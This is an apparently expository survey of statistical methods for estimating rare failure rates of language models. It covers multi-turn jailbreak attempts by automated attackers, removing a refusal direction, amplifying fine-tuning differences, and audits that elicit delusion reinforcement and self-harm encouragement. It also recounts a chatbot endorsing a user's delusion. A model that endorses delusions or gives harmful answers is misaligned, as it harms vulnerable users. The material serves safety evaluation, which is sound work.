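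There may also be more than one kind of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions. Suppose the assistant also fails with a second group of users who differ from the first on all four parameters. If the two groups cause equally many failures, a proposal that draws each parameter independently ends up with a fifty-fifty split for each one. Only one description in eight would then match either group, and the rest would mix traits from both. A mixture proposal, like the one for the two routes in the random walk, avoids this mixing.

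### When the description omits the cause

In the harvest template, the method's benefit depends on which parameters it can adjust. Adjusting only the field size could make Gemini's failures at most 9 times as common, and adjusting only the number of fruits could make them at most 60 times as common. Adjusting both raises the limit to 540 times. If the method could adjust only the names and types of fruit, it would have little to learn, and the test would be about as slow as direct sampling. The estimate would still be unbiased in every case, because the numbers would still vary at random.

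The result is much worse if the simulation leaves out the cause. The field sizes in the template go up in steps of five. If they went up in steps of ten, 35 would never appear, and nearly all of Gemini's failures with 16 votes would disappear. The tester would conclude that the model almost never fails at such problems, and drawing more of them would not change that.

Conversations have many more features that a description could omit. One example, from the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, is a pasted message meant to restore a chatbot's personality. Suppose the description omits such messages, and they cause failures in one conversation in a million, regardless of topic, mood, persistence or length. Adding the failures from the earlier example brings the true probability to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

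If the simulated users never paste in such a message, the estimate settles at 10⁻⁶, half the true value. As with the sudden route in the random walk, it usually settles there even if they paste one in as often as real users do, because a test of 2,300 conversations has a 99.8% chance of containing none of the failures that follow such a message.

Drawing a tenth of the conversations from the original distribution doesn't solve this, because 230 ordinary conversations are very unlikely to contain a one-in-a-million failure. The tester can look for missing features in real transcripts and incident reports, then add them to the description. Once the pasted message is a parameter, the method can sample it as often as necessary.

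## Extrapolating from failures that are easier to see

Nearly all the methods so far require the tester to produce some of the failures being measured. A tester who can't find any can instead measure failures under conditions where they are common and extend the trend. Structural engineers have done this since at least 2009. *Extrapolation Method for System Reliability Assessment* (Qin, Nishijima and Faber, 2012) describes the general approach. Engineers simulate a structure at several safety margins that are too small, estimate the failure probability at each, fit a curve, and extend it to the real margin.

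They also give an example where this doesn't work. A part's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0.999 to 1.999, its load is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the part breaks if the load exceeds the strength. The true failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁷. Cutting the average margin by 5% to 20% gives failure probabilities of about 0.1% to 2%, which lie on a straight line on suitably scaled axes, but extending that line doesn't give the true value. If the lowest strength were 1 instead of 0.999, the part could never break, yet the probabilities at the smaller margins would hardly change (0.125% instead of 0.130% for the 5% cut), so those measurements contain almost no information about whether the real part can fail.

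### Forecasting the riskiest request

A test of 1,000 requests may miss the few requests that are most likely to get a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how risky the worst request will be among many more. They first measure p, the probability of a harmful answer, for each request in the test, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

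Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests a simple shape for the upper tail of such scores. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one request in n exceeds. Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast, exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

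In this formula, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one request in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁹ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 9 to 6, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for one request in 10,000 and about 2 × 10⁻³ for one in 100,000. The average of p over all requests would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and over 99% of that would come from requests rarer than one in 1,000. A tester with 1,000 requests would therefore rely on the fitted line for nearly the whole estimate.

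The main test used 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 requests, with an average error of 1.3 orders.

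In these tests, "harm" meant one exact sentence, such as a sentence naming the ingredients of a toxic gas. The tester can calculate that sentence's probability in a single pass without sampling any answers, which saves a great deal of computation. But the same information in other words doesn't count, so the result may be far below the probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers per request and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in them. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst request in the test would remain the worst. But these failures had to be common enough to appear in a few hundred answers, so the result is weak evidence about much rarer ones.

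Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as the later ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can be much too low if the test lacks a rare kind of request that users send. On real prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They could improve the forecasts by training a model to have a more predictable tail, but this changes the model.

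Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a related forecast in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They made 100 attempts per request to get a harmful answer and predicted the share of requests that would yield one within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Their formula assumes that success rates across requests follow a beta distribution, so the share of requests that have not yet yielded a harmful answer falls as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that such a power law holds only if enough requests have success rates close to zero, distributed in a particular pattern. The model Llama 3 8B lacked that pattern, and attackers broke its safeguards faster than any power law would predict.

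### From a less safe model back to the original

In May 2026, researchers from MIT and the interpretability company Goodfire published Logit Path Extrapolation, which extends a trend between two models. It estimates the failure rate for a single request. The tester needs a second version of the model that fails more often. In the published test, the model was Qwen3-4B and the second version was a copy with its refusal direction removed. The tester blends their logits at every token:

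blended logits = α × (logits of the tested model) + (1 − α) × (logits of the less safe model)

The blend is the tested model at α = 1 and the less safe one at α = 0, and P(α) is its failure rate. The researchers found that log₁₀ P(α) was roughly linear in α where P(α) was below 50%. They therefore measure P(α) at several values of α where failures are common, fit a line to log₁₀ P(α), and extend it to α = 1 to estimate the tested model's failure rate.

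From 200 harmful requests, they took those that Qwen3-4B had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to separate the ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from the ones it would not. Their method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many answers. But this tests only how well the estimates rank the requests, and estimates that were all 100 times too high would give the same ranking. The method also did better than importance sampling, though the importance sampling used the less safe model as its proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

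The researchers state two limitations. The method needs a model in which the behavior is more common, and the straight line is only an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere. The fitting rule may also introduce a bias. With 100 answers per setting, the lowest rate it can use is 1%, and it stops at the first setting with no failures. If the true rate at a setting is 0.5%, the tester sees no failures 61% of the time and leaves that setting out. The rest of the time, the measured rate is at least 1%, which is double the true rate. This makes the line too flat and the final estimate too high.

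### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Developers often fine-tune a model to make a failure rarer and then need to know whether it worked. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) tests this using the change that fine-tuning made. In the paper's main example, Qwen3-8B completes a function that compares two secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

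The first step, amplify, reverses the fine-tuning and continues past the base model:

log-probability of a token = base model's value + α × (base model's value − fine-tuned model's value), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

Here α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0 gives the base model, and larger values give models that fail more often. The idea comes from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, in which amplifying the effect of training on partly bad medical advice raised the rate of harmful answers from one in 10,000 to one in 30. The post presents amplification as a way to find rare behaviors and warns that it overestimates how common they are.

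In the second step, locate, the tester chooses how far to amplify the model. Near saturation, when almost every answer fails, the failure rate can't keep growing, so the line bends. The tester samples 50 to 128 answers at each of many settings and measures how far the amplified model has moved from the base model, which doesn't require judging the answers. This distance levels off near saturation, and a formula converts it into a rough guide to the shape of the failure curve. The tester then picks the highest setting in the last straight stretch.

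The third step, estimate, judges about 1,000 answers at that one setting, α*. The share that fail gives the rate there, P*. The slope s comes from the same failures: for each one, the tester calculates how fast its log-probability rises with α, and the average over the failures is an estimate of the slope of ln P. The estimated rate at any other setting is then

P(α) = P* × exp(s × (α − α*))

The method gives an estimate only when the slope is positive, which means the estimated failure rate is always lower for the fine-tuned model than for the base model. The method therefore can't show that fine-tuning made failures more common.

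### How an error in the slope grows

In the secret-token example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α* = 4.5, a rate of 12.1%. Suppose the estimated slope is 1.7. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away, so its estimated rate is 0.121 × exp(−1.7 × 5.5), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows how this estimate changes if the slope is 0.2 lower or higher.

| Slope | Base model (α = 0) | Fine-tuned model (α = −1) |
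|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.7 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.9 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

A 12% error in the slope changes the fine-tuned model's rate by a factor of three. By comparison, the 8% sampling error in the measured rate of 12.1% hardly matters. If the 124 individual slopes have a standard deviation of 2.2, their average has a standard error of 0.2, so 12% errors in the slope would be common. A larger sample of failures would reduce them.

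If the true curve bends, collecting more failures won't correct the resulting error. If the slope changes by 0.1 for each unit of α, the estimate is off by a factor of exp(0.1 × 5.5²/2), or 4.5, over 5.5 units. The estimate is too low if the curve flattens toward the fine-tuned model and too high if it steepens. Reichherzer and colleagues derive a way to estimate the bend at α* from the same failures, but do not use it in their method. That estimate would be too noisy here, because with the spread assumed above and a normal distribution, its standard error would be about 0.6, six times the bend of 0.1.

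### Results on code

Reichherzer and colleagues' estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. With the same amount of judging, the single-setting slope had a median error of a factor of 1.35 on the targets that both methods covered, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to four settings, as in Logit Path Extrapolation. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of setting. With a setting one unit closer to saturation, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three.

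Twelve of the 41 rates were for complete functions, which can fail in several ways. The two worst extrapolated estimates for these were eight times too low and five times too high. Reweighting the same answers by importance sampling gave one estimate 77 times too low, because none of the failing programs in the direct sample appeared among the amplified ones. Extrapolation estimated the same rate to within a factor of 1.4. It can work without sampling the same failures, but only if their rate follows the same trend.

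On another task, 68% of answers failed at the selected setting, which was close to saturation, and extrapolation would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 11 and 71. The method now gives no estimate if more than half the answers fail, but the researchers added this rule after seeing the direct counts. All the tests used one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

### Extending the line to whole conversations

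Logit Path Extrapolation could work for any test that ends in a pass or a fail, including multi-turn tests, according to its developers, although they report no multi-turn experiment. The tester would run complete conversations at several blends and extend the line as before. Ten blends with 100 conversations each would take only 1,000 conversations, and the tester would not need to multiply weights from turn to turn.

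Some failures depend on an unusual user. As with importance sampling, these stay rare if the tester alters only the assistant, so the tester might see none at any setting. The tester can sample such users more often, but must then extrapolate separately for each kind of user and average the results, weighted by how common each kind really is.

The less safe model must also be more prone to the kind of failure being estimated. Removing refusals makes a model more likely to answer harmful requests, but when ChatGPT agreed with Allan Brooks that he had made a great discovery, there was no refusal to overcome. Suppose the rate of failed refusals follows the line exactly, reaching one in a million conversations in the tested model, and that the assistant also endorses a delusion in one conversation in 100,000 at every blend. At the measured settings, where at least 1% of conversations fail, endorsements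 cause at most one failure in 1,000. In the tested model they cause ten out of eleven failures, so the estimate is eleven times too low. Whenever kinds of failure decline at different rates, the one that declines most slowly makes up a growing share of failures closer to the tested model and flattens the curve.

The slope estimate in Amplify, Locate, Estimate also gets noisier as the text gets longer. Each failure's slope is a sum over all the tokens the model wrote, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to their number. The code samples had about 50 tokens, while a hundred replies of 400 tokens have 40,000. If the variation per token were the same, the standard error of the slope would be about 28 times as large. A long conversation might need less amplification, which would shorten the extrapolation and offset part of this increase.

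A tester could in principle apply the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues by treating each simulated user as a "request". But the tester would first have to estimate the probability of failure with each user, and a single pass through the model can't calculate that for a whole conversation. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate this probability, but only for single requests.

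### Looking for a bend

The simplest check is to measure the rate at a setting between the fitted range and the tested model. In the worked example, the line predicts a rate of 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ at α = 1.5, or about 15 failures in 20,000 answers. With the bend described above, the expected number would be 23. Since such counts typically vary by about four, the tester might not notice a bend that makes the final estimate wrong by a factor of 4.5.

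Another check is to extrapolate from two different less safe models. If the results disagree by more than their sampling errors, at least one of the curves must bend. Reichherzer and colleagues compare each estimate with one made by importance sampling from the same answers. Importance sampling doesn't assume a straight line, but a kind of failure that is missing from those answers won't affect either estimate.

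Reading the failures also helps, because if a new kind becomes more common among them as α approaches the tested model, that is a sign the curve will flatten. In the delusion example, though, endorsements don't make up half of all failures until the total rate has fallen to 2 × 10⁻⁵, where 100,000 conversations would contain about two failures, one of them an endorsement.

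## Subset simulation on twenty-turn jailbreak attempts

All the estimates for language models so far concern a single token or answer, whereas *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works with twenty-turn conversations. Its method is a form of subset simulation, the kind of multilevel splitting that structural engineers use. Engineers usually write the score by hand from their knowledge of how a structure fails. Nobody has a formula for how close a reply is to being harmful, so SCARCE learns its score from examples.

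### A score from inside the judge

A language model acting as an automated attacker spent twenty turns on each of 2,016 behaviors (988 harmful and 1,028 harmless), trying to get Llama-3.1-8B to produce it. This gave 40,320 recorded replies. The behaviors are variants of about 200 from a public benchmark, so the conversations are less varied than they would be if all 2,016 behaviors were unrelated. Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to recognize unsafe content, gives each reply a probability of being unsafe, and a probability above 0.80 counts as a failure.

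The score comes from the judge's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading a reply. Wang and colleagues average the judge's last layer over the reply to get a list of 4,096 numbers, then compress the list to 64 with a small neural network. A reply's score is its position along the first principal component, the direction in which these shorter lists vary most. Finding this direction doesn't require any labeled failures, but the tester must know which end is harmful.

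The score and the definition of failure therefore come from the same judge. If the judge labels a harmful reply as safe, the reply doesn't count as a failure and may also get a low score, so the simulation can't reveal the error.

### Levels set by the data

Like other adaptive methods, SCARCE sets each level so that a fixed share of the current samples, typically a tenth, score above it. Markov chains then produce new samples above that level. If a run passes four levels and 40% of the last samples exceed the final cutoff, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.4 = 4 × 10⁻⁵.

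One estimate with the best score takes about 0.3 seconds, far too little time for a language model to write thousands of replies. The simulation therefore uses numerical representations of replies and runs no new conversations. Liu and colleagues copied real unfinished responses and let the model continue them, which keeps the estimate unbiased whatever score they use. The accuracy of SCARCE also depends on how well its representations match the replies in real use. Parulekar and Liu have the same problem with their fitted distribution of activations.

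### From the surrogate event to the failure

A high score doesn't always mean a harmful reply. The simulation estimates the probability of a surrogate event, A, which is that the score exceeds the cutoff. The tester wants the probability of T, a true failure according to the judge. Two quantities from labeled data connect them:

- precision = the share of replies above the cutoff that are failures
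- recall = the share of failures that are above the cutoff

The probability that a reply is both a failure and above the cutoff equals P(A) × precision, and it also equals P(T) × recall. Therefore

P(T) = P(A) × precision / recall

Suppose that of 1,000 labeled replies, 100 are failures, 40 are above the cutoff, and 30 are both. Precision is 30/40 = 75%, recall is 30/100 = 30%, and the correction factor is 0.75/0.30 = 2.5. If the simulation estimates P(A) as 4 × 10⁻⁵, the corrected failure probability is 2.5 × 4 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴.

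The number of failures that score above the cutoff cancels out of this calculation, leaving 100/40. If only 3 of the 40 replies above the cutoff were failures, precision would be 7.5% and recall 3%, but the correction would still be 2.5. A surrogate that has little to do with the failure can therefore give the right answer on the data used to fit the correction. On other data, the ratio of failures to surrogate events can differ, so the corrected estimate may be wrong.

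Yang and colleagues use their surrogate only to guide the search, and check every sampled text for the actual failure. SCARCE uses its surrogate in place of the actual failure during the simulation, so errors in precision or recall directly affect the result. However, SCARCE can account for failures that its surrogate misses if the labeled data contain enough of them.

### How close the estimates came

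Wang and colleagues first tested SCARCE on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, estimating how often small changes to an image alter the network's answer. A million altered copies of each image gave an average failure rate of 0.403%. The five best scores gave average estimates within about 0.3% of this value, while an existing version of subset simulation gave 0.96%, more than twice as high. Wang and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a badly set threshold in the older method. SCARCE used about 660,000 to 715,000 network runs per image, only about a third fewer than the million-copy reference.

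For the conversations, they multiplied the failure rate counted at each turn by an assumed share of hostile users, then compared the estimate for that turn with the result. They averaged the errors over five turns and four assumed shares, from one user in 1,000 to one in ten. The table shows the best cutoff for each kind of score.

| Score | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 2.6% | 12% |
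| Direction from the average safe reply to the average failure | 2.8% | 12% |
| Fisher's linear discriminant | 17% | 124% |
| Distance from the average failure, scaled by the spread of failures | 57% | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 115% | about 2,000% |
| Safe-to-failure direction, rotated by 90° | about 4,000% | about 22,500% |

The references are much less certain than the 2.6% error suggests. Their uncertainty intervals extend 27.9% to either side on average. If these are the usual 95% intervals, even a perfect estimate would typically differ from the references by about 11%. Wang and colleagues say the 2.6% error should be read as agreement within the references' uncertainty.

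The estimates probably agree so closely with the references because both share the same sampling errors. If no replies to ordinary users exceed the cutoff, P(A) is the hostile share times the fraction of attack replies above the cutoff. The correction is the fraction of attack replies that fail divided by the fraction above the cutoff. Multiplying the two cancels the fraction above the cutoff and leaves the hostile share times the counted failure rate, which is how Wang and colleagues calculated the reference. The comparison therefore tests whether the simulation adds much error of its own, but not whether the counted failure rate is right.

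### Ordinary replies above the cutoff

Logistic regression did badly even though it learns from labeled failures and gave the largest standardized gap between the average scores of failures and safe replies. When nearly all users are ordinary, even a tiny fraction of their replies above the cutoff can outnumber those from hostile users. If η is the hostile share, the relative error from this leakage is

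((1 − η)/η) × (fraction of ordinary replies above the cutoff / fraction of attack replies above it)

Suppose 10% of attack replies and one in 10,000 ordinary replies exceed the cutoff. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, half of the replies above the cutoff come from ordinary users, and the estimate is twice the true value. If one user in 10,000 is hostile, the estimate is eleven times the true value. More samples don't help, because the simulation accurately estimates how often all replies exceed the cutoff, including ordinary ones. For the score based on scaled distance, the estimates stayed at about 0.7 times the reference value whether Wang and colleagues used 20,000 samples or 500,000.

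They recommend choosing the score by a statistic that is sensitive to this leakage, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the safe replies' scores from those of the failures. This statistic ranked the first principal component best and had a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. But both results come from only six kinds of score, and a bootstrap interval for the correlation runs from 0 to 1.

A score can also lead subset simulation to the wrong failures. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives an example of a system with two independent parts. The first part fails if a standard normal variable exceeds 5, and the second if another falls below −4. The second failure is about 110 times as likely as the first, and the system's failure probability is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Subset simulation estimates this correctly with a score that rises steadily toward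 both failures. Breitung then changed the second part's score so that it is almost flat until that part is close to failing. The conditions for failure stayed the same, but the samples moved toward the first part's failure and the estimate fell to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

In another example, with four equally likely regions of failure, only 9 of 50 runs found all four. Breitung stresses that subset simulation gives users no sign of such errors, and recommends using it only where another method can check the result. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) describes the underlying assumption that, as the levels rise, the region above each one gradually takes on the shape of the failure region. A learned score for conversations could violate this assumption if one kind of harm shows up early in the judge's hidden states and another appears only in the harmful reply.

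### A second kind of attack

To test whether the method transfers, Wang and colleagues kept the score and cutoff but used replies to a different kind of automated attack. Of these replies, 7.6% were failures, so with one hostile user in 1,000, the target was 7.6 × 10⁻⁵. The correction from the first attack gave an estimate of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, about 42% too low. After they refitted the correction on labeled replies to the new attack, the estimate was 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, 2.9% too high.

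The old correction was too small by a factor of about 1.8, and again more sampling didn't help. With one hostile user in 10,000, the target was 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. A run with ten times as many samples gave 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ with the old correction and 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ with the new one. Rescaling the published 95% interval to the old correction gives a range of about 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁶, well below the target. Even the intervals for the refitted estimates leave out uncertainty in precision and recall.

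Refitting requires labeled failures of the new kind, because testers can't calculate recall without them. But testers who have those failures can simply count how often they occur. Testers could use failures from attacks in place of failures from ordinary use, but the correction changed by a factor of 1.8 even between two kinds of attack.

### Where the rarity comes from

The model failed at 5% to 25% of the attacker's turns, so none of these failures is rare under attack. The small probabilities come from a multiplication:

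failure rate across all users at turn t = η × failure rate under attack at turn t

If one user in 1,000 is hostile, this gives a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Assuming one in a million instead would make the probability a thousand times smaller without any new evidence about the model. If the real share of hostile users is three times the assumed share, the estimate is too low by a factor of three.

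Wang and colleagues calculate that direct sampling would need one to ten million samples for a 10% relative error at these rates. Their estimate applies when the tester draws users at random. A tester who already knows η can instead sample only attacks and multiply the measured failure rate by η. A 10% relative error then takes 1,900 independent attacks if 5% of them succeed, or 300 if 25% do. For this problem, direct sampling therefore takes little compute, and it needs neither a score nor a correction.

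The formula also assumes that ordinary users contribute almost nothing to the risk. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, and the failure rate is 10% for hostile users and 10⁻⁴ for everyone else, the true overall rate is about twice what the formula gives. Allan Brooks was not trying to get harmful answers from ChatGPT, so a formula like this would leave out cases like his. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling doesn't model how users behave, and that open-ended deployment is outside the paper's scope.

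### Twenty turns, one turn at a time

Each estimate gives the probability of a harmful reply at one turn. The probability that a conversation contains at least one harmful reply also depends on how often the same conversations fail at more than one turn. Suppose 10% of the attacked conversations have a harmful reply at each of the twenty turns. If it is the same 10% every time, the failure probability per conversation is 10%. If the turns are independent, it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With one hostile user in 1,000, these probabilities become 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ across all users.

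The attacks ran for all twenty turns, so a later turn's rate includes conversations that had already failed and is not a hazard either. A tester could use the recordings to calculate the hazards or to count the conversations with at least one failure. The tester could also run subset simulation on whole conversations, for example by scoring each one by its highest-scoring reply. This would require a new correction, with precision and recall measured per conversation.

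### A floor under the risk

Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee that applies at every level of a run. Let P̂ be the product of the measured shares so far, and let P be the product of the true conditional probabilities for the levels selected in this run, which they call the path-wise probability. The ratio P̂/P starts at 1. The proof assumes that, given everything earlier in the run, each measured share is on average no higher than the true conditional probability. The ratio's expected value at the next level is then no higher than its current value, which makes the ratio a supermartingale.

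A result called Ville's inequality limits how high the ratio can go. Suppose it reached 20 at some point in more than 5% of runs. A tester who stopped each run at that moment would get an average ratio above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible because the average can't exceed its starting value. For any δ between 0 and 1, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

P̂ ≤ P/δ at every level

The tester can therefore stop at any level without weakening the guarantee. But the inequality limits how far the estimate can be above the true value. Rearranged, it is

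P ≥ δ × P̂

At δ = 0.05, the true value is at least one twentieth of the estimate. An estimate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ therefore gives a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁶ on the risk. It gives no upper bound, because the proof doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value.

The paper states the inequality correctly but calls it a "uniform upper bound", and an appendix summary wrongly describes the reported probability as "a statistically valid upper bound". A method that always returned zero would satisfy both the assumption and the guarantee. The estimate in Breitung's two-part example also satisfies the inequality, even though it was 110 times too low.

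The assumption is also doubtful in its exact form. At every level but the last, the measured share is fixed at, say, a tenth, so the assumption requires the true share above the chosen level to be at least a tenth. With independent samples, the true share would be slightly lower than that about half the time. For 20,000 samples the typical difference is only about 2%, which hardly matters beside a factor of 20. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* reports that the bias from choosing levels adaptively is inversely proportional to the number of samples and seems negligible next to the random error. Markov chains that haven't explored a level properly could violate the assumption by much more.

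For conversations, the guarantee applies to the surrogate probability multiplied by the correction, which may not equal the true failure probability. In the leakage example, if one user in 100,000 were hostile, the estimate would be about 100 times too high. Dividing the estimate by 20 would then give a supposed lower bound of about five times the true risk.

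## Simulated users, certified failure rates and adaptive audits

SCARCE estimates the chance of a harmful reply at one turn. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that a whole conversation contains one. Its method, C3LLM, defines a probability distribution over five-message conversations, draws 50 conversations from it, counts the failures and reports a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a procedure the paper calls certification. The new part is the distribution, to which the method applies standard statistics.

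### A random walk through related questions

Most tests of multi-turn attacks use a fixed list of message sequences. A list of 20 five-message attacks contains 100 messages. Those messages could form up to 10 billion five-message sequences, but the test covers only 20. C3LLM samples from a much larger set.

For each harmful goal, Wang and colleagues had three language models name people or books connected with it and write five milder questions about each. They kept 20 of these people and books, for a total of 100 questions per goal. They then built a graph by linking any two questions whose meanings were related but not nearly identical (cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.8). A simulated user follows these links from one question to the next.

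This movement is a Markov process, in which the chance of each next question depends only on the current state. The state is the current question and the set of questions already asked, so the user never repeats one. Suppose the first question is one of 100, and the walk then has 20, 15, 18 and 12 unused neighbors to choose from. The probability of that sequence is 1/(100 × 20 × 15 × 18 × 12), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, before correcting for walks that get stuck without reaching the fifth question.

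The researchers used four sampling schemes:

- **Random questions:** The user asks five of the 100 questions at random, ignoring the links. Each question has a 20% chance of starting with a jailbreak text.
- **Linked path:** The scheme draws the last question first, then walks backward along the links.
- **Linked path with a harmful ending:** The last question must be closely related to the harmful goal.
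- **Adaptive path:** After an answer, the user favors neighbors closer to the harmful goal by 2.5 to 1. After a refusal, the user favors the milder ones by the same ratio.

In the adaptive scheme, the questions depend on the tested model's replies. The 50 conversations are still independent draws from one distribution, because the rule for choosing questions is fixed in advance and nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. The Clopper-Pearson interval therefore remains valid.

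### What the 70% figure covers

Wang and colleagues tested six models on 68 goals from a public benchmark, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. They ran 50 conversations for each goal under each scheme, or 13,600 per model. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table gives the median lower and upper limits across the cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random questions | Linked path | Harmful ending | Adaptive path |
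|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
| Mistral-Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |

The paper's headline result, a certified lower bound of over 70% for the worst model, refers to DeepSeek-R1's median of 72% across 40 goals. A lower bound of 72% corresponds to 42 or 43 failures in 50 conversations. About half of the goals had lower bounds below 72%.

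Each guarantee bounds the probability that a five-message conversation, drawn by one scheme for one goal, contains a reply that GPT-4o judges harmful. The bound doesn't apply to DeepSeek's real users, or even to real attackers, unless they choose their questions in the same way.

Measured failure rates depend heavily on the scheme. On the chemical and biological goals, DeepSeek-R1's median failure rate was about 70% with random questions and jailbreaks but 34% with the adaptive path. On cybercrime, Claude Sonnet 4's rate was higher with the adaptive path, at about 32% compared with 9%. A tester who used only one scheme would underestimate how easily some of these models fail.

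Wang and colleagues varied the length of conversations from one to nine messages on one goal. The failure rate tended to rise with length for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude but changed little for gpt-oss and for Mistral, which already failed often in short conversations.

For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower limit on the failure rate was more than five percentage points above the rate for questions asked on their own in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and scheme. Part of this gap arises because five questions give five chances to fail. Context also mattered, since models sometimes refused a question on its own but answered it after several others. The lower limit was more than five points above the result for fixed five-question sequences in only 22 of the 160 combinations.

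Direct sampling is enough here because failures are common. At a failure rate of 85%, 50 conversations give a relative error of 6%. For rare failures, the same test gives a valid but nearly useless result. Nova Premier's median result with two of the schemes was no failures in 50 conversations, which allows a failure rate of up to 7.1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million failure-free conversations for each goal and scheme, or about a billion for the full set of tests on one model.

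### An audit that learns from its results

C3LLM uses a fixed distribution chosen before the test, whereas an adaptive audit changes its approach during the test based on what has worked so far. BLOOM-WILT, a recent adaptive audit, builds on Anthropic's testing tool Bloom.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a process that starts from a written description of a behavior. A language model called the auditor invents scenarios in which the behavior might appear and plays the user in each one. A judge then scores every transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

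This is a failure rate under the auditor's own distribution of scenarios and messages. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they generally don't know how prevalent the behaviors are. The result also depends on the auditor. In one test, they instructed a model to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, found a difference of only 1 point between this model and the normal one, while other auditors found a difference of about 6 points.

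*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) makes the search more aggressive on both sides of the conversation. On the user's side, the auditor tries each scenario several times, and after each attempt it uses the recent transcripts and their scores to write a new strategy. On the tested model's side, the method draws tokens from a combination of the model's ordinary distribution and its distribution when instructed to show the behavior, which favors tokens probable under both. To keep the replies plausible, it excludes any token with an ordinary probability below one in 10,000.

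The method makes five attempts per scenario and selects one transcript. It favors high behavior scores while keeping the average token probability at least as high as in ordinary Bloom transcripts.

Skapars and Manino tested four small models on eight behaviors, using 100 three-turn scenarios per behavior. The table shows average behavior scores for two of the models, converted to percentages. The baseline, which keeps the highest-scoring of eight ordinary Bloom runs, takes about as much computing time as the method it is compared with.

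| Behavior | Qwen3.5-4B, baseline | Qwen3.5-4B, BLOOM-WILT | Gemma-4-E4B, baseline | Gemma-4-E4B, BLOOM-WILT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial bias | 60% | 79% | 65% | 70% |
| Political bias | 84% | 99% | 75% | 80% |
| Reinforcing delusions | 67% | 100% | 91% | 99% |
| Encouraging self-harm | 51% | 100% | 35% | 32% |
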